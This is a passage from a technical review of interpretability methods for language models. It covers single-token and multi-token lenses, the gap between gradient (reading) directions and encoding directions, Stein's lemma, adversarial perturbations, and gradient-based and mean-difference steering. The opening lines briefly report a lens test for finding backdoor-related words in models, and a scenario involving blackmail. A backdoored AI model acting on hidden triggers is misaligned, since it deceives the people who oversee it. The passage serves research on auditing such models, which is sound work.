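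The J++-lens gave a better combined rank than the logit lens in all 12 settings and than the J-lens in 11. It put a word for the backdoor in the top ten in 11 settings. The test measures the quality of the lists, but a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

### Concepts of several tokens

A J-lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept whose name spans several tokens appears in fragments. In the blackmail scenario the lens showed "black", and someone reading its output had to guess the rest. Adding the tokens' vectors doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same vector.

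Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that break off just before the word. To get a vector for each word, the researchers average the hidden states at the end of its passages, subtract the average for the other words and correct for the directions in which hidden states generally vary most. In one test, swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

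The template lens performed about equally well on words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as the words got longer. However, the template lens needs a fixed list of words and a few hundred runs of the model for each word. It doesn't use gradients and, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids the fixed list. Its Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them, so that "black" can become "black hole". It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, and records the hidden states a few words later. It derives a vector for the candidate from these states and compares that vector with the hidden state under study.

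They tested it on 2400 prompts with a known intermediate concept, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the J-lens supplied the first tokens, and for 54.5% when the R-lens, another single-token lens by Blank and colleagues, supplied them. With the template lens, the figure was 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens, so most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was never proposed.

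## The direction that raises a score and the direction that encodes a concept

A J-lens vector shows which small changes to a hidden state tend to raise a token's score. Researchers also want to know how a model represents the concept behind the token, for instance in which direction its hidden states move when a text is about France. The gradient may not point in that direction. The angle between the two can be large, and it can depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

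### Stretching one coordinate

Suppose a score is S = h₁ + h₂, and the average hidden state for texts about France differs from the average for other texts by (1, 1). The gradient of S is also (1, 1), so it points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages.

A second network, in which h₁ is ten times as large and every later weight on h₁ is a tenth as large, gives the same output as the first for every text. Its score is S = 0.1h₁ + h₂, so the gradient is (0.1, 1), while the difference between the groups is (10, 1). The angle between the gradient and the difference is about 79 degrees, compared with zero in the first network.

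The inner product of the gradient and the difference is still 2, because 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1 × 1 + 1 × 1. A step along the difference therefore raises the score by the same amount in both networks, but the gradient points along that step in only one of them.

If an invertible matrix A turns each hidden state h into Ah, a difference v between two states becomes Av, but a gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The weights of a linear probe change as a gradient does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no nonzero rule for converting probe weights into differences works consistently for every invertible A. To compare probe weights with differences, a researcher has to choose an inner product, which defines lengths and right angles. Any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines one, aᵀMb, and the ordinary inner product uses M = I.

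Real transformers allow this kind of stretching in some places. The final normalisation multiplies each component by a learned constant, so we could multiply the first constant by 10 and divide the first column of the unembedding matrix by 10 without changing any score. Yao and colleagues point out that the queries and keys in ordinary attention can be transformed even more freely, because the model uses only their inner product. The residual stream is more constrained because normalisation divides it by its Euclidean length, so stretching one component would change all the others. An angle in the residual stream is therefore less arbitrary than an angle between two keys.

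Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles are facts about that model. They accept this and argue that researchers should check whether an angle is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, makes a simpler rescaling argument about the Jacobian lens. The hidden state at each layer can be multiplied by its own positive constant without changing the function the network computes, if the rest of the network is adjusted to compensate. If the constant is 2 at layer ℓ and 1 at the last layer, the average Jacobian between them halves, so the size of the Jacobian at different layers is no evidence about the function. The lens's ranked list of tokens doesn't change, because the rescaling only multiplies J_ℓh_ℓ by a constant, which the normalisation removes.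 A standard residual connection passes the stream on at its original scale, so the rescaled network would need an extra factor there. The argument also covers only uniform rescaling, which doesn't change directions.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the inner product according to which concepts can vary independently. They study the last step of a language model, from the final state to the token scores. Suppose four words have these unembedding vectors:

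| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The change from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the change from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. The score of "queen" minus the score of "king" has gradient (1, 0). Adding this gradient to the final state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, as intended, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, so the model becomes more likely to answer in French.

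Adding (1, −1) instead raises the first log-odds by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0. Park and colleagues want this direction for steering because it changes one concept without changing independent concepts. The gradient direction (1, 0) is the right one for measuring the concept in a given state.

A causal inner product makes independent concepts perpendicular. In the example, M = [1, −1; −1, 2] does this, since M(1, 0) = (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1). Multiplying the measuring direction by M also gives the steering direction, and Park and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the model has enough independent concepts. To estimate M, they assume that the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives little information about its gender, which lets them use the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For the four words this inverse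 is 4M, which makes the same directions perpendicular as M does.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that this inner product makes almost everything look perpendicular. They found nearly right angles for categories made of random objects, and for joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions. They got the same result with randomly generated unembedding vectors. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for the 2048-dimensional model they tested. So right angles alone are weak evidence that the inner product reflects the structure of language. Steering is a better test because it can fail, for example if a step meant to change only gender also changes the language.

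### Reading a concept and encoding it

The same distinction arises when researchers fit a classifier to data. Haufe and colleagues described it in 2014 for brain recordings, where a classifier's weights often don't show which measurements respond to the signal, because the weights also have to cancel noise.

Let c be 1 if a text contains a concept and 0 if it does not, and let n be noise that affects both components of the hidden state:

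h₁ = 2c + n
h₂ = c + n

The concept raises h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1, so its encoding direction is (2, 1). The best way to read the concept is with h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly c, so the reading direction is (1, −1). Its second entry is negative even though the concept raises h₂, and it is about 72 degrees from the encoding direction. If the model's later layers base a class score on h₁ − h₂, the gradient of that score is also (1, −1).

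Later layers might also use n, which could stand for something like the formality of the text. They can recover it as 2h₂ − h₁. The table compares two steps that raise the score by the same amount.

| Step | Length | Change in h₁ − h₂ (the concept) | Change in 2h₂ − h₁ (the noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | −1.5 |

The step along the gradient is much shorter, but it also changes the formality. The step along the encoding direction gives the state that the same text would have had if the concept were present.

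Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying the reading direction by the covariance matrix of the hidden states gives the direction that encodes the concept. If half the texts contain the concept and n has a variance of 1, this matrix is [2, 1.5; 1.5, 1.25]. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, 0.25), which points along (2, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) derives the same result for the Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier that divides the difference between the class means by the variation within the classes.

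The covariance matrix also solves the problem of the stretched coordinate. If h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, stretching h₁ tenfold gives it a variance of 100. Multiplying the gradient after stretching, (0.1, 1), by the new covariance matrix gives (10, 1), which is the stretched difference. The data can therefore define an inner product that changes with the coordinates.

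### Stein's lemma

One might hope that averaging gradients over many texts would turn a reading direction into an encoding direction. Stein's lemma implies that it does not. If hidden states h follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, then for a function f,

average of ∇f(h) = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, f(h))

Let f(h) be the probability that a text with hidden state h belongs to a class, let p be the share of texts in the class, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average states inside and outside it. Then Cov(h, f(h)) is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so the mean gradient points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance of h. This is a reading direction, the difference between the class means corrected for covariance. Multiplying it by Σ gives the uncorrected difference, μ₁ − μ₀.

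If f is a raw class score instead of a true probability, the right-hand side of the lemma is the slope of the linear function that best predicts the score from the hidden state. Yan and colleagues apply this form of the lemma to each component of the final state to interpret the J-lens.

The lemma requires that Σ be invertible, that f be differentiable and not grow too fast, that the average be taken over the same distribution as the covariances, and that f depend only on h. A language model doesn't meet the last condition, because the score also depends on hidden states at other positions, which are correlated with h. A linear prediction from h can include their effects, while a gradient with respect to h holds them fixed.

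The hardest condition to meet is that the hidden states are normally distributed, especially for a clear-cut concept, because the states then form two separate clusters. Suppose there is a single component h and the function is f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average derivative and the best linear slope are both 3, as the lemma requires. If h is instead close to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3 but the slope is only about 1. With many components, the error can differ from one component to another, which can change the direction as well as the length. Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap and show that the gap is zero if the states are normal or the function is linear.

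### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are the hardest case for the view that a gradient shows how a network represents a class. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 58% confidence. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount, using only the sign of a gradient, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence. A person looking at the new picture still sees only a panda.

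Very small changes can have this effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that one visible pixel is +1 and 100 faint pixels are +0.05 in images of a class, and that these values are −1 and −0.05 in other images. A network that adds up all 101 pixels gives an image of the class a score of 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. Lowering every pixel by 0.1 changes the score to 0.9 − 100 × 0.05 = −4.1, so the network no longer assigns the image to the class, although the visible pixel has hardly changed.

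In this example the gradient does point along the class difference in one sense, because the faint pixels differ between the classes, even though people can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found evidence that this happens in practice. They altered training photographs from CIFAR-10 slightly so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the photograph with that class. Most of these labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on the altered photographs still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that also predict the classes in ordinary photographs.

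In other cases the gradient may be unrelated to the class. Let S = x₁ + 10x₂, where x₂ is 0 in every training image. Training never changes the weight on x₂, because that weight has no effect on the training error, so the 10 could be left over from the random starting values. The gradient (1, 10) points mostly along x₂, even though the classes don't differ in x₂. The gradient alone can't distinguish this case from the faint pixels, so a researcher also needs to check how the data vary.

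Adversarial training makes a network resist such changes by training it on the most harmful perturbations found within a set limit. If the limit is 0.1 per pixel, the faint pixels become useless because a perturbation can turn +0.05 into −0.05. A network that relies on the visible pixel alone keeps a score of at least 0.9, and its gradient points only along that pixel. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) similarly found that the gradients of adversarially trained image networks followed visible shapes and edges. Large steps that raised another class's score produced pictures resembling that class. These networks were less accurate on unaltered photographs, perhaps because they no longer used faint but genuine evidence.

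The gradients of adversarially trained networks are therefore a much safer basis for inferring what a recognisable class feature looks like. Shah and colleagues' finding that these gradients highlight only the digit in BlockMNIST supports this. However, adversarial training protects only against the kind and size of change used in training, so resistance to small changes in pixels doesn't guarantee resistance to changes in a hidden layer.

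### Steering with gradients

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM; Dathathri et al., 2020) was an early way to steer a language model with gradients. A small classifier, or a list of words, rates how well the text fits an attribute such as positive sentiment. Before each new word, PPLM computes the gradient of this rating with respect to the keys and values that GPT-2 has stored for the earlier words, and shifts them along it in several small steps. An extra term keeps the predictions close to GPT-2's own so that the text stays fluent. Recomputing the gradient at every word makes PPLM slow, but it means PPLM doesn't need a single direction for the attribute.

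In Othello-GPT, following a gradient steered the model successfully but left the form of its representation unclear. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves, without showing it the board. A probe with a hidden layer predicted the contents of each square from the hidden states with an error of about 2%, while linear probes had errors above 20%. The researchers then followed the nonlinear probe's gradient to change the hidden state until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. After the change, the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the change.

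This was strong evidence that the model uses information about the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents the board linearly, although the earlier result had seemed to show that it stores the board nonlinearly. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white, linear probes worked well. Adding a fixed vector then changed the model's representation of the board about as effectively as the gradient method had.

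Some newer methods use gradients for only part of the work. GrAInS, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, uses them to select input tokens:

1. Take the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one, and use integrated gradients to find the three tokens that most favour each answer.
2. Mask each group of three tokens in turn and record how the hidden state at the last position changes.
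3. Find the main direction of these changes over 50 examples for each group, and subtract one direction from the other to get a steering vector for each layer.
4. Add the vectors while the model runs, and rescale each hidden state to its original length.

The steering vector itself is thus a direction in which hidden states actually vary. The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns measure truthfulness, recognition of toxic text and faithfulness to a given context, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

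| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 51.19 | 68.00 | 69.27 |
| Mean difference | 44.62 | 58.89 | 69.32 | 51.49 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 60.98 | 70.94 | 69.15 |

GrAInS did slightly better than the mean difference on the three target tests and damaged general knowledge far less. The rescaling in step 4 may account for part of that advantage, but the choice of tokens clearly matters too. The average over those tests was 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens, 55.4% with plain gradients and 59.8% with integrated gradients. Unlike many comparisons of attribution methods, this one measures whether the attributions are useful for changing the model.

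*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients for the steering direction. The goal is to stop a code model from reproducing particular programs it has memorised. A Fisher discriminant w detects hidden states that belong to those programs, and a separate steering vector v changes them.

Removing a little of the hidden state h's component along a unit vector u changes h by −η(u · h)u. If g is the gradient of the model's error on the correct next token with respect to h, the error changes by about −η(u · h)(g · u). The method sets v to the u that gives the largest predicted increase in error, averaged over the memorised programs. When the detector fires strongly enough, the method subtracts a multiple of v from h.

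They tested two code models on two collections of programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one collection, a measure of overlap with the memorised code fell from 0.485 to 0.004. The model still solved 76 of 164 problems on one programming test, down from 78, and 219 of 378 on another, down from 225.

The detector direction w and the gradient direction v were only weakly aligned at every layer. Using w both to detect memorised code and to change the output left more of that code in all four combinations of model and collection. This is good evidence that the direction that best identifies a state need not be the best one for changing the output. But v doesn't seem to represent the memorised programs either. It damages predictions generally, and the detector makes the method selective by limiting where v is applied. When Shan and colleagues applied v at every position, the model solved none of the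 378 problems in three of the four combinations and only 37 in the other.

### Mean differences and probe directions

The most common steering vector is still the mean difference between hidden states with and without a behaviour. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that adding this vector to the states without the behaviour brings them closer, in average squared distance, to their paired states with it than adding any other fixed vector would. The theorem doesn't involve the model's output, so it cannot guarantee that the vector changes the output efficiently.

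In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference had the highest accuracy for all seven behaviours. For refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the weights of a trained classifier and 64% for the main direction of variation among the differences. For self-awareness the figures were 80%, 36% and 32%. Im and Li note that the standard way of setting the classifier vector's length can make it too short, which may have put it at a disadvantage, although they tuned a multiplier for each method.

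Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at the same side effect. They adjusted the steering strength until each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the reading direction and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance. In the shared-noise example, a very small λ gives the reading direction (1, −1), and a very large λ gives the encoding direction (2, 1). When λ equals the average within-class variance, which is 1, the direction is (1, 0).

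The test covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best direction for reading the concept was near the point where λ equals the average variance. A random text with the concept scored higher along this direction than a random text without the concept 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. In a wider test over ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading direction in 59 of 60 combinations.

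The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best reading direction was only 21–64% as effective as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective, and an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56%. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for reading and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the general separation between reading and steering directions remained.

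They also transferred directions between models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Because steering vectors and probes transform differently, they moved steering vectors (the mean differences) with the map from the first model to the second, and probes with the transpose of the map in the other direction. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the second model's probe performance above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the second model's steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text.

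### When gradients do better

Sadeghi and Becker tested probe directions, which are gradients of a classifier fitted to the hidden states, but not gradients of the language model's own output. The output gradients contain information that neither a probe nor a mean difference has. If two groups of prompts differ in length as well as sentiment, the mean difference includes the effect of length even if the output doesn't depend on it. Suppose the score is S = h₁ and the mean difference is (1, 5), where the 5 comes from prompt length. A unit step along the mean difference raises the score by about 0.2, while a unit step along the gradient raises it by 1.

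Gurnee and colleagues' concept vectors are a kind of mean difference. They seem to contain a lot of such material, since the small part made up of J-lens vectors produced most of their effect in the swapping tests.

A gradient also has an advantage when researchers want a small change to one output on one prompt, or when they can specify the output but have no matched examples of the behaviour. It can adapt to each prompt, which helps when no single vector fits them all. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours and found that mean-difference steering was less reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in different directions.

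Mean differences work better for larger changes. They keep the hidden state closer to states the model normally produces, and they don't depend on a slope that may hold only for a short distance. They are also less likely to raise the score through a leftover weight like the one on x₂, because the classes' hidden states don't differ in that direction.

### What a successful intervention proves

If adding a vector to the hidden state makes the model name the intended class more often, this proves that later layers respond to a change of that size and direction on those prompts, but not that the model normally encodes the class along that vector. In the example with shared noise, adding (0.5, −0.5) works as well as adding (2, 1), but only (2, 1) matches how the concept changes the state.

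A vector can also succeed because it contains the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, patched hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked only for the answer. For each question, they averaged the states that led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They used averages instead of probe weights, following Haufe and colleagues. Turning a single hidden state towards this direction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

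But building each direction required knowing the right answer, and averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. The result shows that a suitable state exists for most questions. It is much weaker evidence for a general direction for solving the task, since each direction may largely encode the answer to its own question.

A change in a lens's reading also doesn't show how much the model uses a direction. Mazaheri found three components whose effects on the J-lens reading of a concept were within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

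To show that a model encodes a concept along v, a researcher needs evidence that hidden states move along v when the concept changes, and that moving them along v by a similar amount changes the relevant behaviour without disturbing unrelated ones. Random directions with the same side effect are a useful control. Sadeghi and Becker used such a control when they steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on questions where the models' wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next. Steering along the mean difference raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while steering along a random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1.
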